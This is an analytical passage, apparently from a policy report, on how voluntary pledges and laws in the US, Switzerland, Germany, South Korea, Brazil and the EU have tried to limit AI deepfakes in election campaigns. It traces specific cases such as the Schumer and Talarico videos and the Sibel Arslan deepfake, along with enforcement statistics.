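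That episode supports the fear that a practice can become established before the public objects. It also shows that people can overestimate a technique. Velez and colleagues describe the measured effects of microtargeting (tailoring messages to small groups or individuals) as modest. Generative AI makes it cheaper to write a separate message for each group, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects this to make targeting more effective. Consultants seem comfortable with such targeting. In 2025 the AAPC described using AI to identify voters who had probably lost a job or were under financial stress, then tailoring emotional appeals to them. Its members broadly considered this kind of targeting ethical.

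In 2018 Facebook began publishing an archive of political advertisements, which let outsiders study some of the older targeting. But a chatbot's conversations stay on voters' phones and the vendor's servers, so someone would probably have to share a screenshot for a scandal to start. Nathan Rifkin, whose company sells texting tools to progressive campaigns, told NPR that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

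## Voluntary pledges and which of them held

Consultants, parties and technology companies have all promised to refrain from deceptive AI without waiting for a law. Such promises are easy to make, so their value depends on who signed them, what they forbade, who could enforce them, whether any signatory broke them, and what happened then. There seems to be no public case of a signatory being penalized for breaking one. In Switzerland and Germany, the politicians best known for fakes or unlabelled AI pictures belonged to parties that had not signed the pledges. In the United States, the main pledge binds consultants but not the candidates and party committees that publish the advertisements.

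### The consultants' ban on deepfakes

In April 2023 the 32-member board of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, voted unanimously to condemn deepfakes in campaigns. AAPC (2023) published the policy on 3 May, about a week after the Republican National Committee released its video of an imagined second Biden term. The policy defines a deepfake as AI-made video, pictures or sound that is derived from a person's likeness or voice, closely resembles reality and is "intended to lead voters to deceptive conclusions". The ban also covers uses outside advertising. Members may still produce satire if the audience understands it as satire, but they may not use a deepfake even with a warning label.

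The consultants held that a label does not excuse a deepfake, which is a stricter position than most state laws take. By June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Three of them prohibited certain fakes and the other 28 required disclosure, so in many states a fabricated advertisement can stay in circulation if it carries a notice. Most voters agree with the consultants. In the AAPC Foundation's 2026 poll, 93% rejected a fabricated video of an opponent even when it carried a notice, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*.

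The association also has a way to enforce its policy. Members sign its code of ethics every year, and anyone can file a complaint with its Ethics Committee. Under AAPC's published complaint rules, penalties range from a reprimand to the loss of awards and, for serious or repeated violations, expulsion. But the association describes itself as "not an investigative body" and generally does not ask complainants for more evidence. It keeps the process confidential and decides whether to announce anything.

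Complaints must arrive within 180 days of when the complainant knew, or should have known, about the conduct. For anyone who saw the Schumer video when it came out on 17 October 2025, that period ended in mid-April 2026. The period for the Senate Republicans' first Talarico video ended in September. A complaint about the Ken Paxton campaign's advertisement depicting Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon would be on time until about the beginning of March 2027.

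No public report shows the association disciplining a member over any of these advertisements. The process is confidential, so the association may have issued private reprimands, or nobody may have complained. The most likely reason is that the code covers only active members. A committee's own staff can make a fake with cheap software without being bound by the code. An expelled consultant could keep working, since nobody needs a licence to advise candidates.

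In AAPC's *Professional Code of Ethics*, members also promise not to support any individual or organisation that resorts to practices the code forbids. Taken literally, this means that if the Schumer video counts as a deepfake, a member who raised money or bought airtime for the Senate Republicans' committee should have dropped the account. Axios reported that by April 2026 the committee had made more than half a dozen AI advertisements against Democrats.

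### Does a real quotation make a deepfake acceptable?

The Schumer video tested the policy's definition, which depends on whether the maker intended to deceive. The committee had labelled the video, though the policy treats labels as irrelevant, and it also argued that the quotation was real. That argument is hard to reject under the policy, because a committee that used a real quotation can always say it did not intend to deceive.

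The committee had a strong reason to want the answer to be yes, one that any pledge would have to outweigh. It told NOTUS that the video had cost nothing and had brought more than 1.7 million views to a quotation that about 100,000 subscribers had seen.

At the 2026 Reed Awards, an industry event in South Carolina, Reed Elman of the firm HGCreative called the technique the "deep-not-so-fake" and predicted more of it, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’*. Nicolas Magalhaes, another speaker on the panel of Democrats, objected that Schumer had not agreed to the use of his voice and face, but said he did not quite know how to write rules that would solve the problem. The largest association in his trade had adopted a rule almost three years earlier, but the rule had not settled the question. The association's 2026 survey had found its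 members divided on the technique.

### A ban beside a compliance guide

On 8 October 2025, nine days before the Schumer video, the association released a guide to help members comply with the states' deepfake laws. Its announcement (AAPC, 2025) listed advice on disclosure and consent and a chart of each state's penalties, but did not mention the 2023 ban. The association kept the full text of the policy containing the ban on its website after the guide came out, so the ban still stands. The two documents are compatible, since the policy is about ethics and the guide is about avoiding lawsuits, but a member could satisfy most of the state laws with a labelled fake that the policy forbids.

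The association's awards, the Pollies, show a similar change of emphasis. In 2023 the board made deepfake advertisements ineligible. The 2026 contest opened on 5 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Schumer video, with a new AI division. AAPC's *2026 Annual Pollie Contest Categories* (2025) lists prizes for the best use of AI in direct mail, television and digital advertisements. AAPC's *Rules & Entry Fees* requires entrants to comply with the code of ethics but has no separate clause on deepfakes. The prizes do not break the policy, because an advertisement can use AI without being a deepfake, but they reward the skills that a deepfake requires.

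The association also opposed a 2024 Federal Communications Commission proposal to require political advertisements to disclose AI content. AAPC objected that the rule was too broad, would harm protected speech and "fails to address the true problem" of deceptive content. The objection has some merit, because labels on harmless uses of AI put voters off candidates who have done nothing to deceive them. It would be more convincing if the association could point to a case in which its own narrower rule had stopped someone.

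By October 2026 the association's director of advocacy, Julie Sweet, was discussing AI mainly in terms of effectiveness. She told Greenwood that the goal for campaigns "still remains to get to 50 percent plus one" and that the question was whether the technology helped. She meant AI in general, and she added that voters' concern grows as AI becomes a tool of deception. Still, the association's position is close to what Chafetz and Pozen call decomposition, because it has never withdrawn the ban but consultants can interpret the definition to permit the most tempting technique.

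### The Swiss parties' code

Five Swiss parties signed a joint code, the *KI-Kodex* (2023), four weeks before the federal election of 22 October 2023. The Social Democrats, the Centre, the Greens, the Green Liberals and the small Evangelical People's Party promised to declare any AI used to make pictures, sound or video for a campaign, and not to use such material in negative campaigning.

The code binds only the national parties. Their head offices agreed to tell cantonal branches and candidates about it, but branches and candidates did not have to follow it. It has no monitor, complaints procedure or penalty.

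Two large parties stayed out. The Radical-Liberals (FDP) thought it "absurd" to ban AI from negative campaigns when Photoshop could produce the same effects, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss political parties agree to limit use of AI ahead of elections*. The FDP's board had already adopted its own pledge on 11 September. In *Einsatz der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der politischen Kommunikation* (2023), the party promised to declare its use of AI and not to deceive the public by attributing false facts or statements to other parties' politicians.

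In July, the FDP had become the first Swiss party to run a poster campaign with an AI-made photograph, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal elections 2023* (2023). The poster attacked climate activists, so the five parties' code would have forbidden it, but the FDP's own promise allowed such posters if the party disclosed its use of AI.

The right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), the country's largest, made no pledge. It asked how anyone would decide what counted as negative campaigning and who would monitor it, according to The Swiss Times' *Rules for Interacting with Artificial Intelligence by Political Parties* (2023). Both questions are reasonable, and the code doesn't address either. The five parties' rule is still easier to apply in one respect, because nobody has to prove an intention to deceive. The difference shows when the promises are applied to three kinds of AI use, assuming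 each is labelled.

| Promise | Real quotation in a faked video (Schumer) | Invented scene played as a joke (Sherrod Brown and the leftover cake) | Clone of the party's own candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American consultants | Forbidden if meant to deceive | Probably allowed as satire | Forbidden if meant to deceive |
| Five Swiss parties | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Swiss FDP | Arguable, since the words were real | Probably allowed | Allowed |

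Only the five-party code clearly rules out the Schumer video, and it also bans harmless jokes. Parties and consultants wrote these promises mainly to protect politicians from each other, and none of them clearly rules out a labelled clone of a party's own candidate. Yet 84% of voters in the AAPC Foundation's poll called it unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate, and 80% still did when the campaign disclosed it.

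### The fake video of Sibel Arslan

Peter Keller, the SVP's general secretary, had told Swiss radio that anyone who used AI crudely would get caught and face the consequences. On 16 October 2023, three weeks after the five parties announced their code and six days before the vote, the SVP parliamentarian Andreas Glarner posted a deepfake of Sibel Arslan, a Green member of parliament, on X and Instagram. Titled "If Sibel Arslan were honest", it made her appear to make political statements contrary to her beliefs.

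Arslan sued Glarner, who did not contest the case, and in November a Basel court ordered him to pay almost 4,000 Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliamentarian has to pay damages for fake video*. Parliament's committees later lifted his immunity so that prosecutors could investigate him, the last by 8 votes to 2, according to Bluewin's *Glarner may be investigated for fake video*. The committees' majorities gave prosecution more weight than freedom of expression in an election campaign.

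Keller was right that Glarner would get caught, but the consequences came from a court, after the election. The code played no part because Glarner's party, the SVP, had not signed it. The SVP remained the largest party.

There seems to be no report that any of the five signatories broke the code in 2023. This is only weak evidence that they kept it, because no one was assigned to check. An undeclared AI-generated picture on a party branch's Facebook page could easily have escaped notice.

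Schelling's reasoning about coalitions suggests why the FDP's separate promise mattered. Suppose that each of the seven parties that uses fakes loses one point and takes three, spread evenly, from the other six. If all seven use fakes, each ends a point down. If only the SVP and the FDP do, the five signatories each lose 2 × 3/6, which is also one point, so the code gains them nothing. If the SVP alone does, the other six lose only half a point each. The five signatories therefore needed the FDP to hold back too, even if it would not sign with them. (Real parties differ greatly in size, so this is only a rough guide.)

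By the same figures, the code should have failed. A signatory that joined the SVP in using fakes would gain 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, while one that kept to the code would lose half a point. If none of the five used fakes, the simplest explanation is that they did not expect fakes to win them votes.

### Germany's agreement without the AfD

German parties signed a fairness agreement on 22 December 2024, nine weeks before the federal election. It covered campaign conduct in general, not only AI. In *Fairnessabkommen* (SPD, 2024), they declared that they would fight attempts to damage public debate by illegitimate means, which would surely include faked footage of a rival. A party that believes another has broken the agreement is supposed to raise the matter through the parties' managers. This makes complaints easy to settle quietly, but voters can't tell how many there were.

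The agreement also rules out cooperation with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). The signatories had reasons for this unrelated to AI, but it meant that the agreement could not restrain the party that used AI most. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *KI und Wahlen*, a study of the 2024 European and state elections, found that the AfD used AI intensively to produce emotional and polarising content, and that parties and other users often left AI content unlabelled. The foundation is close to the Christian Democrats, who signed the agreement, so it is not a neutral judge of the AfD. But the same pattern held in the 2025 campaign, when the AfD published far more synthetic images than other parties. Most of them looked like photographs, and many had no clear label.

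The mainstream parties used AI less both before and after they signed, so their restraint in 2025 is weak evidence that the agreement changed their behaviour.

### Promises made for 2024

Two larger pledges covered the 2024 elections and had the same weakness: some of the groups that mattered had not signed, or the signatories were removed from the campaigning. In April 2024 European political parties, the alliances to which national parties belong, signed a code of conduct for June's European Parliament elections. They promised not to spread misleading content, whether or not AI had made it, and to label AI-generated material. But national parties run the campaigns, so an alliance could keep its promise while a member party ignored it. During the French campaign the non-profit group AI Forensics found unlabelled AI pictures, mostly from far-right parties.

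Twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a voluntary pledge at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. It covered deceptive AI content that faked candidates or officials or gave voters false information about how to vote. The companies agreed to work on detecting and tracing this content and to respond to it on their platforms, but they did not promise to ban or remove it. Each company judged its own performance.

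The companies' commitments ran only through 2024, so they had lapsed before the Schumer video, the false announcement in Buenos Aires that Silvia Lospennato had withdrawn, and the Fidesz campaign. Each company still has its own policy, such as the one under which YouTube labelled the Schumer video. These policies are stronger than pledges between parties because they cover people who never signed anything, but a company can change its policy at any time.

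### Restraint without a pledge

Formal promises have been scarce since then. James Talarico's "Made by humans, not AI" described one advertisement and did not commit him to anything afterwards. The Democratic Party's restraint in the 2026 midterms apparently did not come from a joint pledge with Republicans. No Indian party made the promise campaigners asked for in 2024.

Democrats have behaved much like the Swiss signatories without signing a pledge, holding back for a year while their rivals ran many AI-generated ads. Restraint is therefore possible without a pledge. Both groups were already wary of AI, so the Swiss code may have mostly reflected its signatories' existing preference.

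### Which features go with compliance

None of the pledges included all the main rivals, so the cases can't show whether a pledge works better when they all sign. The parties most willing to use AI in attacks stayed out or were kept out. Nor did any pledge have an outside monitor with the power to publish findings on each signatory. The University of Amsterdam's work on the Dutch local elections has since shown that monitoring is practical, although its researchers counted posts and did not check compliance with a pledge.

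The pledges differ in how narrowly they define the offence. The FDP's definition is the narrowest and forbids little that the party had shown it wanted to do. The five-party code is much broader, but both appear to have held in 2023, so the difference mattered little while the signatories weren't tempted to break them. The definition mattered more in the United States, where the consultants' test of intention gave the Senate Republicans' committee an argument it could not have made under the five-party code.

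The spending limit for American presidential nominees was also voluntary, and it lasted from 1976 until Obama declined it in 2008. Public money gave both rivals a reason to accept the limit, and because a regulator could enforce it, each could expect the other to comply. None of the AI pledges offers signatories a comparable incentive or assurance, apart from the approval of voters who notice.

Fact-checkers or election researchers could make such a pledge more valuable by publishing a list of signatories and their breaches during the campaign. A party that kept its promise could then use the list against a rival, as Democrats used Trump's refusal to release his tax returns against him. The pledge would also work better if it covered candidates and local branches, where an embarrassing video is most likely to start, and defined its terms without relying on anyone's intentions.

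A pledge's effect on behaviour is visible only when signatories are tempted to break it. Good evidence would be a signatory that is losing a close race, has the software and still doesn't use it, or one that used fakes before signing and stopped afterwards. The Swiss parties gave up little in 2023 because realistic video was harder to make then. Their code has no end date, and they will give up more by keeping it in the next federal election, due in October 2027.

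## Laws on AI in campaigns and how far they held

A law, unlike a pledge, binds parties that never agreed to it. To limit AI fakes, legislators and electoral courts have mainly banned them in the weeks before a vote, required labels, banned deceptive fakes at any time, and regulated paid political advertising. Each method leaves gaps, and parties have often been able to stay within the law by publishing earlier or through someone else.

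### South Korea's 90-day ban

In the 2022 presidential campaign, the conservative People Power Party used an AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, to give cheeky answers to voters' questions. Voters in their twenties and thirties liked it, and Yoon won. That June, some of the party's local candidates used an avatar of him to make videos in which the new president seemed to endorse them. The National Election Commission could do little because the law set no penalty.

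In November 2023, a parliamentary committee at first leaned towards allowing AI content with a label, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). Jang Dong-hyeok, who now leads the People Power Party, objected that lawmakers could not easily define fake videos and that the room for abuse was "extensive". His argument helped turn the committee towards a complete ban for the 90 days before an election. The ban covered the avatar that his party had made famous less than two years earlier.

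The resulting Article 82-8 of the election law, quoted by the legal journalist 김, bans AI-generated sound, images and video for campaigning from 90 days before the vote if the material is hard to distinguish from reality. The ban covers making, editing, distributing, showing and posting it. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $7,000 to $35,000). Outside that period, realistic AI material is legal if its maker labels it clearly.

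During the 90 days, the ban covers labelled deepfakes as well as unlabelled ones, and authorised clones of a party's own candidate as well as fakes of an opponent. The prosecutor does not have to prove an intention to deceive, so the ban avoids the weakness in the American consultants' pledge, which depends on intention. The minimum fine for a deepfake is 10 million won, and under a separate clause of the election law, a winner fined 1 million won or more for an election offence loses office.

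South Korea's ban on election deepfakes took effect on 29 January 2024, ten weeks before a parliamentary election. The election commission found 129 illegal deepfakes in the first nineteen days, according to The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). According to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases*, by the eve of the vote it had requested 384 deletions, issued one warning and made two requests for compliance. That is about seven fakes a day at the start and five a day afterwards, although campaign material normally increases as a vote approaches.

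The numbers then jumped from a final total of 388 for 2024 to 10,510 for the presidential election of June 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. The police figures in the table come from 최 (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*, and the last count of deletion requests in 2026 comes from Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

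| Election | Deletion requests for deepfakes | Other steps by the election commission | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, April 2024 | 388 | 1 warning, 2 compliance requests (by the eve of the vote) | No separate figure |
| President, June 2025 | 10,510 | Action against three people | 26 people investigated, 3 sent to prosecutors |
| Local offices, June 2026 | 10,319 (a week before the vote) | 32 warnings, 2 criminal complaints, 1 request for an investigation (two weeks before the vote) | 87 people investigated, 26 sent to prosecutors |

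A weaker law can't explain the 27-fold rise between 2024 and 2025, because the law didn't change. The most likely cause is that AI software became easier to use. In April 2025, when Koreans were using AI to turn their profile pictures into cartoons, the commission warned voters that anyone could now make such images and that posting them to support or oppose a candidate could be a crime. Part of the rise may also come from the commission searching more widely. It has had a 440-member team working on false information since December 2025, and it uses software to detect fakes that its staff cannot spot.

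Growth in deletion requests from one election to the next almost stopped in 2026. The total rose by about 212 a day in the last full week of May, so it probably ended near 11,800, about 12% above the 2025 presidential election's. The 2026 ban lasted the full 90 days, from 5 March, whereas the 2025 election was a snap vote and the commission's special team started work only on 9 April. But a presidential race attracts more attention than local ones, so the two totals don't establish whether Koreans had become more or less willing to break the rule.

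The commission has mostly asked for fakes to be deleted and seldom punished anyone. By 20 May 2026 it had made 8,832 deletion requests and taken 35 stronger steps, or one for every 252 requests. The chance of punishment per person is higher, because one person can be behind many posts. The police investigated more than three times as many people over deepfakes as in 2025 and sent 30% of them to prosecutors, about the same share as for election offences in general. They were also handling all election crime themselves for the first time, which may have added to the totals.

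It is unclear how many of those 26 people worked for a campaign, or how many went to trial. When the time limit for charges ran out on 3 December 2026, prosecutors had indicted 1,947 people for offences in the local elections, including 138 winners, according to *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명* (윤, 2026). The total includes 254 people accused of spreading smears and falsehoods, but there is no separate figure for deepfakes.

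### Two Korean campaigns under the ban

In February 2026, Park Seong-jin, who was seeking the Democratic Party's nomination for mayor of a district in Ulsan, posted a fake news report in which an AI-generated anchor announced that *TIME* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. The 90-day ban had not yet begun, but on 9 February the commission complained to the police, accusing him of spreading false information. He withdrew two weeks later. His is the clearest case of a mainstream candidate's campaign ending after an official response to his own fake, though he may also have had other reasons to withdraw.

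Korea JoongAng Daily called this the first deepfake complaint to the police since the law changed. But OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025), a machine-written summary of press reports, reports that the commission acted against three people during the presidential race. Both can be right if the earlier cases went to prosecutors rather than the police.

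The other case concerned a much bigger race, for governor of South Gyeongsang. On 28 May 2026, six days before the vote, a member of Park Wan-su's campaign said that it had staff making deepfakes to defame his rivals, and that provincial civil servants were involved. Park, the incumbent and the People Power Party's candidate, won. Asia Business Daily's *Police Raid Gyeongnam Provincial Office Over 'Deepfake and Election Interference' Allegations* reports a claim that the campaign had spread 32 deepfake videos since mid-March, and a denial that anyone had ordered fakes to defame an opponent. The commission referred nine people to prosecutors, and in June about ten investigators searched the provincial government's headquarters, Herald Business reported.

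In November the police decided that the videos were not hard to distinguish from reality, according to 이 (2026), in *'선거법 위반' 박완수 지사 불송치...캠프 12명 송치*. They did not refer Park to prosecutors, for lack of direct evidence, but referred twelve other people for other offences. Prosecutors indicted ten of them on 2 December. *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져* (정, 2026) lists charges over payments for making promotional videos and electioneering by civil servants, but no deepfake charge.

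The police had read the ban more narrowly than the commission had the year before. In April 2025 the commission and an association of Korean internet companies said that even the slightest chance of misleading voters would make a deepfake illegal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. If prosecutors and courts adopt the police's reading, a campaign can attack an opponent with AI video throughout the 90 days as long as the result looks artificial. Argentina gives crude fakes similar protection, because its test for electoral deception is whether a fake could keep its target from working out the truth. This may be a sensible place to draw the line, since crude fakes deceive fewer people, but it also makes the same conduct a crime or not depending on the software.

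Much of the remaining material comes from people whom parties can disown. In May 2026, an AI-made picture circulated that showed a man from behind, wearing a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket and carrying shopping through a market. He resembled Cho Kuk, the party's leader, who was standing for parliament. Thousands of people saw the picture before it was found to be fake, and Cho's campaign said that it had not made it. Commission officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why they interfere with posts made "out of fan support". The officials also can't search private chat groups on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

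Platforms often delete illegal election posts too late to matter. Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to remove them from 2022 to 2025, and foreign platforms such as Facebook and YouTube took 13.6 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*. A deepfake posted on Instagram in the last week of a campaign could easily still be online after the vote. But 70% of these posts broke rules on publishing opinion polls, so platforms may remove deepfakes faster or slower than the average.

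### Why the Texas ban missed the Talarico videos

Texas passed the first American law of this type in 2019. The law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video with intent to deceive and publish it within 30 days of an election to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. The offence covers only video, so it does not apply to calls that use a cloned voice.

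The Senate Republicans' committee released its first fake of James Talarico in March 2026, after the primary on 3 March. The Texas ban covers only the 30 days before an election, and his next election was on 3 November, so the ban would not apply until 4 October. The table compares the dates of several fakes with the pre-election periods in the laws of Texas (30 days) and South Korea (90 days) and in a 2024 California statute (120 days). For the video of John Cornyn, the relevant vote is the March primary.

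| Fake | Published | 30 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Paxton's video of Cornyn dancing with a Democrat | January 2026 | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Senate Republicans' committee's video of Talarico | March 2026 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Citizens for Sanity's song about Talarico | June 2026 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Paxton's video of Talarico writing in a Bible | Early September 2026 | Outside | Inside | Inside |
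| Fake withdrawal announced by Mauricio Macri in Buenos Aires | The night before the vote | Inside | Inside | Inside |

All four Texas fakes were published outside the 30-day period covered by the state's law, two of them by about a month or less. This does not prove that anyone timed them to avoid the law. Campaigns and their allies also publish early to shape voters' view of an opponent before he can do so himself, and because the law requires an intent to deceive, each publisher would have had a defence in any month. A prosecutor would also have to decide whether leaving a video online since March counts as "publishing" it in October.

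A short ban still has a purpose. Macri's party had a few hours to answer the fake, when it could not legally campaign, while Talarico had almost eight months to answer the first one about him. The effect of the AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested also faded over the following months, so a fake in the last week should do more damage than one in March. But a ban limited to the last few weeks does little to protect a norm, because it implies that fabricating an opponent's words is acceptable for the rest of the year. Gould warned about this sort of implicit licence.

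### Compulsory labels

Most American states with election deepfake laws require labels on deepfakes instead of banning them. The number of states with election deepfake laws grew by about five between 2025 and June 2026. These laws differ over which content needs a label, how large the label must be and who can sue. A campaign for the US Senate must follow its own state's law, but people in every state can see a video it posts on X.

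The laws fall furthest short in their exemptions. Many states require a label only if the material would deceive a reasonable viewer, and the campaign is the first to judge whether it would. Most of the AI advertisements in Wesleyan's 2026 count had no label, but many of them didn't need one, so the count does not measure how often campaigns broke the law. Where a label is required, campaigns can comply with type so small that viewers may miss it.

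Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The rule covers parties but not private individuals acting for themselves. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a notice that does not spoil them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious, so a texting bot like those American campaigns use could not legally pose as a volunteer.

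The Act's duty to disclose deepfakes was scheduled to start on 2 August 2026, almost four months after Hungary's election and more than four months after the Dutch local elections. In the Dutch elections, about 90% of the posts that researchers flagged as AI-made carried no label. Both campaigns took place after the law had passed but before the duty applied, and few parties chose to comply early. Sweden, which voted in September 2026, was among the first member states to hold a national election after the starting date.

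Repeating the Dutch count in the same municipalities at the next local elections would show whether parties obey the duty to label. If the share of unlabelled posts fell from 90% to 20%, the law would be the most plausible cause. Researchers would also need to check whether unlabelled fakes had moved to the accounts of private supporters, who have no duty to label them.

### Brazil's ban without a time limit

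Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which runs elections as well as judging disputes about them, adopted one of the broadest bans in February 2024. Its resolution bars campaigns from using synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies whether the person is alive, dead or fictitious, even with permission. It would have stopped an Indian party from using a synthetic version of the late Karunanidhi to attack the national government, and would stop a candidate from cloning his own voice for holiday greetings.

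The resolution bans deepfakes, and a candidate who breaks the ban risks losing the candidacy or, after winning, the office. Platforms are liable if they don't promptly remove deepfakes. Campaigns must prominently label other AI-made material, except for routine retouching and the common montage that makes a candidate and a supporter appear together in one photograph. They may use a chatbot, but it must not pose as the candidate or any other real person.

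Unlike the Texan law, the rule is not limited to the 30 days before an election, so publishing a fake in March does not make it legal. But it covers only election propaganda, not political messages outside campaigns. In mid-2025, more than a year before the next general election, the governing Workers' Party spread AI-made videos in favour of taxing the rich. Unlike the fakes the court had in mind, these mostly used invented characters to argue about a policy. But they show that a party can get its supporters used to synthetic video before the campaign rules matter.

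In the municipal elections of October 2024, electoral judges handled deepfake cases town by town, ordering deepfakes taken down and imposing some fines. The heaviest penalty, unseating a mayor, is harder to use because it overrules the voters, and a judge has to be convinced that the offence was serious enough to justify that. The same prohibition applied in the general election of October 2026, when far more was at stake for any judge who considered removing a winner. A modest penalty that judges impose within days may deter more than a severe one they hesitate to use.

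### The EU's rules on paid advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each paid political advertisement must show who paid for it, how much they paid, and which election it concerns. Advertisers can target people online only with personal data that those people gave for this purpose and with their explicit consent, and cannot profile them using sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before a vote. Fines can reach 6% of a company's turnover.

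The regulation does not restrict the content of the advertisements. A party could pay to promote a fake of its opponent and comply with all these rules by disclosing its name and the price. The regulation also mostly does not cover a fake that the party posts without paying anyone to spread it, and the AI Act covers only the labelling of such a fake.

Google and Meta left the EU's political advertising market because they found the regulation too burdensome. As a result, honest parties lost the easiest way to reach voters who didn't already follow them. Parties lost less if they had large followings or, like Fidesz in Hungary, allies willing to disguise advertisements as something else. The shift from paid to unpaid material happened mainly because the sellers had withdrawn, and what parties then chose to post can't be credited to or blamed on the regulation.

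The shift also made parties harder to monitor. Google's and Meta's archives had recorded who paid for political advertisements and roughly how many people saw them. The companies no longer sell them in the EU, so researchers have to collect unpaid posts themselves, as the Dutch and Hungarian teams did.

### Older laws and the penalties people paid

In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the US Federal Election Commission to specify in a new rule that deceptive AI fakes violate its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. In September 2024 the commission refused and instead issued an interpretation under which the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

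That reassurance covers little. The rule bars a federal candidate, or the candidate's staff or agents, from falsely claiming to speak for another candidate or party on a damaging matter. A party committee acting for itself is not a candidate, so the rule hardly applies to the Schumer video. The same is true of Citizens for Sanity, an outside group, unless it acted as a candidate's agent. Paxton was a candidate, but his advertisement showed a fake Talarico speaking for himself, not Paxton claiming to speak for him, and it is doubtful whether the rule covers that. The commission could not have ruled on the Schumer video in October 2025 anyway, because since the spring it had lacked the four members it needs to act.

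The largest American penalty for a political deepfake was also imposed under a law not written for AI. Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant, arranged calls in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the January 2024 primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, and a telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, whose campaign said it knew nothing about the calls. The campaign was not penalized.

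No American campaign appears to have paid a penalty under a state deepfake law. European politicians and parties that paid, such as Andreas Glarner in Switzerland and the Dutch Party for Freedom, did so under general law rather than laws specific to AI.

Taiwan's prosecutors expected existing law to cover many AI fakes. *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), by the research centre of the Supreme Prosecutors Office (最高檢察署), examines which Taiwanese laws someone would break by spreading a fake like the 2023 image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the American stock market. One law bans spreading falsehoods by any method to get a candidate elected or defeated, if this could harm the public or another person, and carries up to five years in prison. Such a law covers crude fakes as well as realistic ones, whether made with AI or Photoshop. But prosecutors have to prove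 what the speaker intended, and that takes longer than a campaign lasts.

### Free speech and satire

American courts have been the greatest obstacle to laws on fakes. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a man who lied about winning a medal, the Supreme Court held that speech does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. A state that restricts political speech because of its content normally has to show that no milder measure would work.

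Two California laws on deceptive election content failed in court. In 2024 Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice belittled her qualifications, and Elon Musk shared it on X. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that September by signing several laws. One banned materially deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote, and another required large platforms to block or label it. Kohls sued, and in October a federal judge, John Mendez, suspended most of the 120-day ban, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down both laws, ruling that the first violated the right to free speech and the second conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

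The ban allowed satire that carried a notice, but the notice had to be as large as the largest text in the video, and on Kohls's parody it would have filled the screen. A narrower labelling rule might have survived, since the judge at first left in place a requirement that audio-only fakes carry a spoken notice. Newsom soon began mocking Donald Trump with AI pictures, a kind of political humour that a rule without an exemption for satire would catch.

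Minnesota's law survived its first challenge. It bans deepfakes made to hurt a candidate or influence an election during a set period, and a candidate convicted under it forfeits the nomination or office. In January 2025 a judge refused Kohls's request to suspend it, partly because no reasonable person would take his parodies for real footage, so the law did not threaten him. X sued over the same law that April, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee challenged Hawaii's in June. The Minnesota decision suggests a possible compromise, since a law limited to fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe leaves most satire alone. South Korean police applied almost the same distinction to Park Wan-su's videos.

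Opponents of these laws also argue that the remedy for a false video is a true reply. This is persuasive for a fake published in March about a Senate candidate with a large following. It is much weaker for a fake published the night before a vote, or one about a candidate for a local office whom no reporter covers. The argument also overlooks that a candidate can rebut a false claim that he wants to close hospitals more easily than a fake video of him saying so, because the video uses his own face and voice as evidence against his denial.

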